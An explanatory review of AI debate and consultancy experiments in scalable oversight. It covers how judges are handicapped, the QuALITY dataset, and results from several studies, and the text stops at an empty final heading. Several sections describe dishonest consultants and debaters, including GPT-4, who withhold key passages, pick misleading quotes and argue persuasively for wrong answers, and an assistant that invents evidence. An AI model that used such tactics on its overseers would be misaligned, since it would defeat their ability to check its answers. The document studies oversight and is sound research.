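# Hidden-Information and Time-Limited Judges in AI Debate and Consultancy Experiments

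## How do experiments make a judge weaker than the debaters?

In AI research, debate is a method for supervising systems that know or can do more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not have settled it alone reads the exchange and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win debates should do best by arguing honestly. Debate is one proposed method of scalable oversight, meaning supervision that stays reliable as the supervised systems grow more capable.

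Someone asks an AI system whether two drugs are safe together, or whether a proof holds, and has no way to check the reply. Researchers cannot test a judge on questions that nobody can check, because they could not tell whether the judge was right. They therefore use questions with known answers and handicap the judge, so that the judge cannot check the answers during the experiment.

### Sandwiching

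Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the general scheme, which they took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who lack some skill or knowledge that the task needs, try to get reliable answers from a model that is more capable than they are but not trustworthy. Experts, who could do the task properly, only mark the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get only sound medical advice from a language model, without consulting a doctor or the literature. The model was trained on far more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a great deal of outdated and uninformed writing. Bowman and colleagues relaxed the scheme in their own trial, where participants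 could only chat with the model and the answer key of an existing multiple-choice test replaced the experts. Debate experiments have mostly used an answer key too.

### Debate and consultancy as procedures

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, give the fullest account of how a session runs. Most of their debaters were members of a university debate team, who stood in for AI systems more skilled than those of the day. A debate goes like this:

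1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and writes down a starting probability for each.
2. Each debater draws one of the answers at random and writes an opening statement without seeing the opponent's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and revises the probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The debaters reply in turn. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotation from the source text. The software highlights these excerpts as word-for-word matches (verified quotes), so the judge can rely on them even when trusting nothing else.
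5. The judge either pays a small penalty for another round or stops, in which case the latest probabilities are the verdict.

The software also withholds both debaters' speeches until both have been submitted, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and a judge could learn to identify them by the delay.

The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without the penalty, a judge who ends at 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, one who stays at 50% scores −1, and one who ends at 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. A judge maximizes their expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The penalty discourages long debates, because in a debate without end the debaters could quote the entire source and the judge's handicap would disappear.

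Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and fixed more of the format. Debaters write simultaneously for three rounds, and the whole transcript is limited to 900 words. The judge only reads in the basic version but can ask questions between rounds in the interactive version.

In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that each round offers the judge as much text and quotation as a round of debate. They also assigned the consultant's answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. Khan and colleagues got the same balance by running each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for each answer.

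Michael and colleagues chose this even split to represent the worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that technique, people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training is as likely to reward a fluent argument for a false answer as one for a true answer. The split also makes the scores easy to interpret. Always believing the consultant gives exactly 50% accuracy, the same as tossing a coin in a debate, so any accuracy above that has to come from the judge's ability to tell good arguments from bad.

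Consultancy is a rather weak baseline for debate, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They add a variant called open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer. This is presumably closer to a real assistant, which is right more often than chance but still sometimes wrong.

### What the judge lacks, and how experimenters take it away

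A judge can go wrong because of a knowledge gap or a reasoning gap. Someone choosing between two used cars without the service records has a knowledge gap and may well pick the one that has been in a crash. One page from the right file would settle the matter. Someone with ten minutes to work out which of two loans costs less over twenty years has a reasoning gap. Every term is printed in full, but the calculation has to include fees, a rate that changes after year three and a penalty for early repayment. More time or skill would help them do that calculation, or check somebody else's, but more information would not.

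Experimenters have three main ways to weaken a judge, and they differ in which of these gaps they try to create.

Hiding the source text is the most direct way to make a judge weaker than the debaters. The debaters read a story, while the judge sees only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters say or quote. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both use this design. It imitates a knowledge gap, because language models draw on far more text than any supervisor has read. Fiction suits the purpose because the judge cannot know the plot beforehand. In 91% of the debates that Michael et al. ran, the judge's starting probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. They call this a limited notion of an expertise gap and say it is unclear how the result would carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasion.

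A time limit lets judges see the source but keeps them from reading it properly. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, showed judges the passage and the arguments together for 90 seconds, then gave them 30 more to settle on an answer, so that they couldn't just read the passage and find the answer themselves. They wanted to imitate a person facing a text that contains the answer but would take a long time to search, and they admit that the limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), allowed five minutes per judgment, based on a pilot with no time limit on the arguments. Three quarters of the better pilot judges' responses to the opening arguments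 took no more than 101 seconds, and three quarters of their later responses with the passage in view took no more than 195 seconds, which together come to just under five minutes.

A time limit weakens some people more than others. Bowman and colleagues also used a five-minute limit, on stories that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, in a test where people had a chat assistant instead of debaters. Without the assistant, one of the five participants scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. The researchers suspected that this person was good at speed-reading and left them out of the results, since someone who can already do the task can't serve as a non-expert. The exclusion makes sense, but it means that the group's weakness came partly from selection.

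In the shared-information design, the judge is a weaker model than the debaters but has the same information and no time limit. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue over mathematics problems, logic puzzles and exam questions, with weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. They argued that only hiding text from the judge tests too little, because superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning and creativity as well as in factual knowledge. They call questions with a source article "extractive" and those without one "closed". Closed logic puzzles come close to isolating a gap in reasoning, but on closed chemistry questions the weaker judge may also know less chemistry.

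Only the time-limited and shared-information designs give the judge access to all the information, so only they can plausibly imitate a gap in reasoning ability. Whether a time limit causes the same kind of error as a lack of ability is a separate question.

### QuALITY, the test behind most of these experiments

Michael, Khan, Parrish and their respective colleagues all drew questions from *QuALITY*, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether language models could understand long texts. Kenton and colleagues included it among their nine tasks. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 texts, which average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks together) and are at most 6,000 words long. About three quarters of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, and most of these stories are science fiction. The remaining texts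 are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, many with degrees in literature or experience teaching it. A writer read the whole text and wrote ten questions, each with four possible answers. Two groups of readers then tried the questions. One group, with no time limit, read the full text carefully, answered, and said whether each question had a single best answer. Three of these untimed readers answered each training question, and five answered each evaluation question. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that most of the untimed readers found ambiguous or unanswerable.

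The other group, with five readers per question, had limited time with the text. They studied the question and its answers for as long as they liked, then pressed a button that revealed the text for 40 seconds. They could skim or search for keywords. After the text disappeared, they had five seconds to choose an answer. Writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question that was hard to answer by skimming, meaning that most timed readers got it wrong while untimed readers answered it as the writer intended and found it unambiguous.

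The timed readers averaged 48.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. Pang and colleagues put every question that most timed readers missed into a subset called QuALITY-HARD, which has 3,360 questions, almost exactly half of the total. As a check, they had three fresh readers answer each of 367 sampled questions without a time limit. The majority answer was right 97.0% of the time on the easier half and 89.1% on HARD.

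The hidden-passage experiments start from HARD, whose questions were selected because readers given 45 seconds failed on them, and filter it further. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Michael and colleagues did the same and also dropped any question that could be settled from a sentence or two of context, since a debater could have won those with a single quote. The time limit is used only to choose the questions, and the judge in the experiment is restricted in a different way, by never seeing the passage.

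Untimed readers said that 26.1% of HARD questions needed at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% of the easy ones, which is only weak evidence that HARD questions demand broader reading. The timed readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round of collection to 58.4% in the last, so the label depends partly on who was skimming and how experienced they were. The filter does remove questions that a keyword search can answer, but it is a weaker guide to how much reasoning the remaining ones require.

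### Baseline and ceiling

An experiment needs a no-help baseline, which is the judge's accuracy without any argument from debaters or a consultant, and a full-access ceiling, which is the accuracy of someone who reads the whole source with no time limit. Suppose judges pick the right answer 75% of the time after reading debates. The debates helped a lot if the same judges would have scored 50% unaided, but very little if they would have scored 73%. It matters just as much whether a person with full access would have scored 78% or 98%. The form the baseline and ceiling take depends on how the experiment handicaps the judge.

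| Design | No-help baseline | Full-access ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-information | Judge sees only the question and the answers | Judge reads the whole text |
| Time-limited | Judge has the text for the same short time, without arguments | Reader has the text and no clock |
| Shared-information | Weaker judge answers alone | None of this kind, since the judge already sees everything |

A judge who can't see the passage should score 50% when choosing between two answers, but it is better to measure this baseline than to assume it. Khan and colleagues found that people who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, presumably because the wording of the answers hinted at the correct one. Michael and colleagues point out that model judges may also have seen the stories in training, since the stories are in the public domain.

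Deciding what counts as help is difficult in time-limited experiments. In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues ran one condition with only the passage and another with the passage plus the snippets the arguers had picked out, but without the arguments. Only a comparison with the snippet condition isolates what the arguments add, because pointing a hurried reader to the right paragraph helps even without an argument.

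Estimates of the highest accuracy a judge could reach are less certain than they look. For human judges, Khan and colleagues used the 89% that Pang and colleagues reported for HARD, and treated it as a lower bound because their own questions had passed a stricter filter. Michael and colleagues instead asked debaters, who had read the stories, whether the official answer was correct, and estimated a ceiling of about 92.5%. Most of the gap between these figures and 100% comes from flaws in the questions, which no judge can be expected to overcome. For closed problems, a natural substitute is the accuracy of the stronger model working alone, which was 84% in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues.

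The share of the gap that the help closed is the judge's gain over the baseline divided by the distance from baseline to ceiling. In Bowman and colleagues' timed reading test, individuals scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the chat assistant, against a published ceiling of 93.5%, so the assistant closed about 63% of the gap. But that ceiling is a majority vote of three readers. Pooling the participants' answers as well, with more weight for the more confident, raises the scores to 50.0% and 86.0% and the share to about 83%. For the exam questions in the same study, the ceiling was 90%, an unmeasured figure that the test's creators had hypothesized for a committee of experts.

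## What happened when judges had the passage but little time?

Three experiments from 2022 gave people a question about a long story and too little time to read it. In two of them, Parrish and colleagues added arguments for each of two answers, and the arguments did not help. In the other, Bowman and colleagues added a chat assistant that got about four questions in ten wrong by itself, and accuracy rose by 28 points. All three experiments are old for this field. Paid people wrote the arguments, and the assistant was a 2022 model.

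### Ninety seconds with the arguments

Parrish and colleagues eventually wanted to train language models to argue for competing answers. In April 2022 they tested whether good arguments written by people help a hurried reader at all. They tried out 24 freelance writers and kept the best 14. Each writer read a story in full and argued for one of two answers to each question about it. An argument could run to 500 characters, roughly 80 words, and came with one to three snippets from the story of up to 250 characters each. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

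Each question in QuALITY has three wrong answers, and the researchers paired the right answer with the most tempting of them. Either at least three of the five readers who skimmed the story for QuALITY had chosen that wrong answer, or more than half of the untimed readers had judged it the best decoy, or both.

One question asks what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot. The right answer is that he doesn't realize people in a smart bar will treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his quaint behavior at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes a real line from the story, in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward than a watch, to portray him as a man of simple needs. The judge has 90 seconds to check the quote and make the harder decision of whether it answers the question.

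The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had all scored above 90% on a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting the timer. Clicking a snippet took them to its place in the story. Three workers judged each question, earning 15 cents per task and another 40 cents for a right answer. About one task in ten was an easy attention check, such as a question where the argument for the wrong answer was about something else. The median worker got 88.9% of these checks right, so most of them were trying.

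Each worker rotated through three conditions, always with new questions. One condition showed only the passage, another added snippets from both sides, and a third added the arguments as well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, split by which group of earlier readers the wrong answer had tempted, and the median time workers took. The top row covers about half of the questions.

| Wrong answer had tempted | Passage | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
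|---|---|---|---|
| Both timed and untimed readers | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Timed readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Median time taken | 69 s | 54 s | 57 s |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points and made people faster. Adding the arguments then lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect, which seems fair because the differences are small, though all three are decreases.

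Comparing only the passage with the full package would have made debate look mildly useful, with a gain of 1 to 5 points. The middle column shows that the excerpts account for all of that gain. Judges did better with the excerpts even though half of them came from writers arguing for the wrong answer.

The gains from the snippets were modest. The experiment had no readers with unlimited time to compare against, but Pang and colleagues reported 93.5% accuracy for such readers on the original four-answer questions. The snippets closed between a sixth and a third of the gap to that figure.

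Judges also responded to features that have little to do with truth. For every ten extra words in an argument, they were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer. Correct and incorrect arguments were about equally long, so favoring longer ones could not have made judges more accurate. Each extra snippet made judges 4.2 points more likely to choose an answer when they saw the arguments and 2.8 points more likely when they saw only the snippets.

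### Would more time have helped?

Two full-length arguments, with the usual two or three snippets each, total about 370 words, which takes about a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace, so judges with ninety seconds had no time to read the story itself.

Parrish and colleagues had tried different time limits on a smaller pool of workers while the writers were still producing arguments. They began with 60 seconds. Several workers complained that they didn't have time to read the arguments, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions in the next round. In the last round, they allowed 120 seconds for half of the questions and 90 for the rest. Accuracy improved very slightly from 60 to 90 seconds and was, if anything, slightly lower at 120 than at 90. Where longer limits did help, they helped most when workers had only the passage. If the arguments were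 useful but too long to absorb, one would expect extra time to help most when workers had the arguments too.

Accuracy in the pilot was flat between one and two minutes, and the researchers inferred that reading time was not what held the arguments back. They also conceded that 120 seconds might still be too short, with workers rushing just as they did at 60. Someone with two minutes for a 5,000-word story is skimming just as much as someone with one, so the pilot doesn't show whether accuracy would change at ten minutes.

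Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate than those who took less time, and the slight positive trend among those who saw arguments was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about the effect of time because it compares different people. Some are slow because they are careful and others because they are lost, and the two could easily cancel out, so the comparison doesn't show how the same person would do with more time. Most workers didn't use all the time they had, as the medians in the table show. Practice made a small difference, with accuracy rising by about four points between a worker's first ten tasks and last ten in all three conditions.

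The researchers then surveyed workers who had done at least ten tasks in every condition, and 91 replied. Of these, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 had ignored them from the start or gave up on them partway through because they found them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fit neither description. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those who read the arguments and those who ignored them, but people who said they read the snippets did significantly better than people who didn't.

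Parrish and colleagues thought that general mistrust was a logical response to a format in which one side is always wrong, and perhaps even a desirable one, but they hadn't intended judges to ignore the arguments altogether. Judges who skipped the arguments were effectively in the snippet condition. The average for the full package therefore mixes them with judges who read the debate, which makes any effect of the arguments, good or bad, look smaller than it was.

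### Counter-arguments and five minutes

The writers of the opening arguments never saw each other's work, so they had no chance to expose each other's mistakes, which may be how debate helps. In October 2022, Parrish and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments to the same questions and opening arguments. New writers each attacked one of the existing arguments and earned a bonus when a judge sided with them, 20 cents if they were defending a correct answer and 75 cents if they were defending an incorrect one.

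Two raters scored a sample of arguments about four stories, from 1 to 10, on how close each came to the best case that could be made. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones, while counter-arguments averaged 7.9 for correct answers and 7.1 for incorrect ones. About 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for incorrect ones, clearly responded to the argument they were attacking.

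The judges were also a stronger group. The researchers hired 32 of 144 applicants, favoring teachers, writers and lawyers. After a pilot, they kept the 16 who were most accurate when they could see the passage. Each judgment now had a five-minute limit. Judges answered once after the opening round and again after the counter-arguments. The experiment compared judges who had the passage and snippets with judges who also had the arguments. No judges had the passage alone, because the earlier experiment had shown that snippets help.

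Judges answered on a seven-position slider, with the middle position for abstaining. The researchers first used a simple payment scheme in which a fully confident right answer earned 60 cents, a fully confident wrong answer lost 60 cents, and abstaining earned 15 cents. Under this scheme, judges earned the most on average by abstaining when they were less than about 60% sure. Judges were more confident than expected, so the researchers switched to a scheme that encouraged abstention. A fully confident right answer then earned 45 cents, a fully confident wrong answer lost 55 cents, and abstaining earned 20 cents, which raised the threshold to about 75%.

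The next table gives the full results in percent. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of answers that were correct, excluding abstentions.

| Payment scheme and stage | Judge also had arguments? | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, opening round | No | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 81 |
| Simple, opening round | Yes | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 78 |
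| Simple, after counter-arguments | No | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81 |
| Simple, after counter-arguments | Yes | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 78 |
| Abstention encouraged, opening round | No | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 82 |
| Abstention encouraged, opening round | Yes | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82 |
| Abstention encouraged, after counter-arguments | No | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83 |
| Abstention encouraged, after counter-arguments | Yes | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 83 |

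Under the simple payment scheme, judges who saw arguments did about three points worse than judges who didn't. Under the other scheme, there was no difference. The counter-arguments, which the experiment was meant to test, had little effect. Under the simple scheme, judges who saw them went from 72.8% to 72.2%.

The researchers ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the differences between conditions are larger than the judges' ordinary variability would produce. It covered three factors: whether judges saw arguments, whether the judgment was an opening or later one, and the payment scheme. With abstentions left out, none of these had a significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination. When abstentions were counted as errors, only the payment scheme had a significant effect, because judges abstained more when abstaining paid better. An analysis of the full seven-point scale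 also found an effect of payment (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01) and no others.

The 12 in that formula suggests that only 13 judges had complete enough data to be included in the test. A test this small could easily miss a real effect of a few points in either direction. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from debate in this setting, but much weaker evidence that the arguments did harm.

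Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may mislead judges more when little is at stake. With simple payments, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. These differences weren't significant, and the two payment schemes ran one after the other, so practice may account for part of the change. Some judges told the researchers that they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to look indecisive. The researchers then reminded everyone that abstaining was a key part of the task, and that reminder may have changed behavior as much as the money did.

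Judges who had snippets but no arguments scored 74.8% with five minutes, compared with 72% to 74% with 90 seconds in the earlier study. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the later judges were a selected group and could abstain. Excluding abstentions, the later group scored 81%, though some of that improvement must come from skipping the questions they found hardest.

### A chat assistant under the same limit

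Bowman and colleagues also allowed five minutes, but they replaced the two arguers with a single chat assistant. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which they had trained to be helpful in dialogue. It received the whole story at the start. The participant could scroll through the story, ask the assistant anything, and pick one of four answers with a confidence level. When time ran out, the software submitted the selected answer.

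After excluding the suspected speed-reader, the researchers counted results from four participants, who each answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The participants scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, and all four scored above 71% with it. The assistant alone did better than the unaided participants but worse than the assisted ones. It scored 59.2% when asked directly, and 66.9% when the researchers had it reason step by step twenty times and kept the reasoning that a separate scoring model rated highest.

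Participants also became better at judging their own accuracy. Their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, and the average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy fell from 17 points to 7. But on the 89 questions where their pooled answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, those answers were right only 88% of the time.

Participants mostly used the assistant to find things in the passage. One said the most reliable strategy was to ask a question, then request a quote containing the answer that they could look up in the passage. Even a paraphrase often contained a distinctive name or object to search for. Participants found the assistant much less dependable on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent things or read too much into a few words.

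One conversation was about what a space patrolman named Dennis had lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace. When the participant asked for the relevant excerpt, the assistant claimed that the visit had let a space pirate escape, but the paragraph it gave as support was about Dennis rereading a letter from his girlfriend. When the participant asked whether Dennis ever gets mugged, the assistant said yes and then described a space battle. The participant worked through the details of the four answer options separately (the mugging, the girlfriend, the stay in rehab) and still chose correctly.

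The time limit restricted what people could do. On the exam questions in the same study, which had no time limit, conversations averaged 10.9 turns and participants cleared the assistant's memory twice per question, often to see if it would repeat its answer. On the timed stories, conversations averaged 6.3 turns and participants almost never cleared the memory. They also tended not to ask about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, which they had found useful on the exams.

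This was a very mild form of consultancy. Bowman's assistant had no assigned answer to defend, and it didn't have the question unless the participant typed it in. The instructions warned participants that they would get less than three quarters of the questions right if they simply asked it for the answer. Its errors weren't deliberate, and a quick search of the text could often catch them. A consultant who wanted to mislead would presumably choose quotes that a search would confirm, as the writer defending Si's gold watch did. So the 28-point gain shows that a hurried reader can benefit from an unreliable assistant, but it doesn't show how the same reader would do with a dishonest one.

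Another worry is that participants simply combined what they already knew with blind trust in the assistant. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reanalyzed Bowman's data and found signs of this on the exam questions, where participants were significantly less likely to be right when a conversation went beyond one turn. That would fit a policy of answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the assistant when they didn't. This policy can't explain much of the result on the stories, since few people would already know an obscure piece of science fiction. Someone who always deferred to the assistant should have scored around 59%, but participants scored 77%. The difference more likely came from the passage, which they could search to check the assistant's claims.

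The sample is tiny, and participants learned the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible when supervising a system on questions whose answers nobody knows. No one used the assistant on the stories without a time limit, so the study can't separate how much the time limit hurt performance from how much the stories' difficulty did. The assistant's own score of 59% doesn't indicate what a current model would score.

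### Time limits since 2022

No debate or consultancy experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have limited its judges' time, though researchers have continued to weaken judges in other ways.

Some experiments rely on judges' lack of expertise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 non-experts judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, argued by copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers capped each turn at 100 words to hold the judges' attention, which was the closest they came to addressing time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles that the debaters could cite, a version of the hidden-information design.

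Other experiments use a weaker model as the judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) has GPT-4o-mini judge stronger models on school math problems, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker model gives better training feedback after a debate than after a consultancy. A time limit has no obvious equivalent for these judges, because a language model processes the whole text no matter how long a person would need to read it.

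## What happened when judges never saw the passage?

Debate began to help once judges could not see the story at all. In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, people who read debates chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% for people who questioned a single consultant. Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, and their human judges reached 88%, compared with 78% for consultancy. Three further projects trained models to win debates of this kind or refined the models' prompts, with smaller and less certain gains.

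The models in these experiments are several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The comparisons within each experiment are still informative, because the judge got nearly all the facts from the arguments.

### Debates between people

In the study by Michael and colleagues, nineteen people at New York University took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Debaters read the whole story, which averaged 27,700 characters. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, because one debate would reveal part of the plot.

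Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant in some sessions, but the judge was always a person.

| Type of session | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
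| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

The gap between 84% and 74% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after accounting for differences in judges' skill), and a few different verdicts would have made it non-significant. The order of the sessions may also have favored debate. The researchers added consultancy in June, when participants had been judging debates for months. Participants learned the right answer after every session, so they could improve with practice, and they had much less practice with consultants.

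Judges of human debates came within 8.5 points of 92.5%, the estimated accuracy ceiling for someone with full access to the passage. The true ceiling could be higher. Debaters rated about 10% of the official answers as arguable and 3% as wrong, but they can often guess the intended answer even when they disagree with it. Judges also differed a lot in skill. The two best got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the better half scored at least 90%.

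Human debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters. Consultancies revealed 5.8%, yet their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains weight when the opponent could have refuted it but didn't. A consultant's unsupported claims don't gain weight this way, so the consultant has to keep quoting.

### When should a judge stop?

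The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge puts on the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops after the opening statements with 80% on answer A scores −0.32 if A is right and −2.32 if it is wrong. If that 80% is well calibrated, the average is −0.72.

Suppose another round has a two-thirds chance of strengthening A's case and raising the judge's confidence in A to 95%. Otherwise, a good rebuttal brings it back to 50%. The judge's expected score from continuing is then −0.52, or −0.57 after the 0.05 penalty for the round, so the judge should ask for it. If the round strengthens A's case and A is right, the judge's final score is log₂(0.95) − 0.05, or about −0.12.

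Michael and colleagues set the penalty for each round so that a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. Judges still stopped too soon, perhaps because another round also took time and effort. Everyone earned an hourly wage, so the score affected only their place on a leaderboard. Debaters had their own leaderboards, and scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. They had no penalty for length, because it would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

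A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Only the judges of human debates did better than that on average. Judges in the other three settings averaged below −1, even though they were right 74% to 80% of the time. The fee accounts for about 0.15 of their average loss, and confident mistakes account for much of the rest because logarithmic scoring penalizes them heavily. Judges in all four settings were overconfident when they were at least 90% sure. Even in human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

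### Why judges went wrong

The researchers read every wrong verdict from the human sessions and labeled its causes, sometimes several per verdict. These are the main ones, as percentages of the wrong verdicts:

| Cause | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52 | – |
| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 20 | 46 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20 | 38 |
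| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 24 | 29 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8 | 25 |
| Honest side didn't respond to its opponent | 0 | 21 |
| Question was faulty | 4 | 13 |

The accuracies imply about 25 wrong verdicts in consultancies and 24 in debates, so the 52% is about 13 sessions and the 46% about 11. The people who designed the experiment did the labeling.

A dishonest consultant only has to leave out the paragraph that undermines its answer. Judges developed ways to push back, such as asking the consultant to extend a particular quote, requesting excerpts from the beginning and end of the story, or describing a rival account and demanding evidence against it. Dishonest consultants learned to reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. An honest consultant might well say the same, so judges got very little information from this reply.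 In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote the missing paragraph.

In a third of the debates that judges decided incorrectly, the judge stopped after one round or right after switching sides, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Requiring one more round would prevent this.

Michael and colleagues expect debate to improve as debaters become more skilled, because honest debaters would miss less evidence. They expect consultancy to get worse, because dishonest consultants would hide evidence better. Their comparison with GPT-4 partly fits this. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges did worse when GPT-4 defended the right answer, with 74% accuracy, apparently because they could catch its clumsy lies but didn't fully trust it even when they hadn't caught it lying.

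GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. But the AI sessions didn't differ significantly in accuracy from the human ones, or from each other, so the evidence for the trend is weak. More skill would also help dishonest debaters, and the researchers acknowledge that only further experiments can show which side gains more.

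### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues used models as debaters, so they could vary the debaters' skill deliberately, mainly through best-of-*N* sampling. For each turn, the debater writes *N* versions of its argument. A second model, which can't see the story, reads each version next to a dummy reply that only insists the other answer is better, and estimates how likely a judge would be to side with the debater. The version with the highest estimate goes into the debate. The correct answer plays no part in this choice, so the procedure selects only for persuasiveness. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of every argument.

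| Judge | Saw only question and answers | Consultancy | Debate | Had the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 92.5% in the bottom row is the measured accuracy of a model that read the story. Michael and colleagues also estimated a ceiling of 92.5% from their debaters, but the match is a coincidence.

For model judges, debate closed about 62% of the gap between baseline and ceiling. For human judges, the ceiling is at least 89%. Debate closed 97% of their gap if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%.

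The researchers picked 21 human judges from 30 trainees based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their choices. They didn't select for accuracy, because someone supervising a model on questions without known answers couldn't either. In the final test, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Unlike the judges at New York University, they got no feedback on their answers after training, so they couldn't learn a debater's habits from its past lies.

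The result also held in the team's smaller experiments with different prompts, models and word limits. Accuracy in debates that judges could only read ranged from 86% to 92%, and debate beat consultancy every time the researchers tested both. Each experiment used new questions, though the team was refining its methods as it went.

Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates. This is surprising, since judges who can ask about a point they're stuck on ought to learn more. Michael and colleagues had thought that such questions probably made debates more useful. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear when judges only read the transcript (p = 0.001) and marginal when they could ask questions (p = 0.048).

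People judging these debates were underconfident, so their confidence was useful for filtering verdicts. After the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. Combining up to six judges' verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

### Did more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

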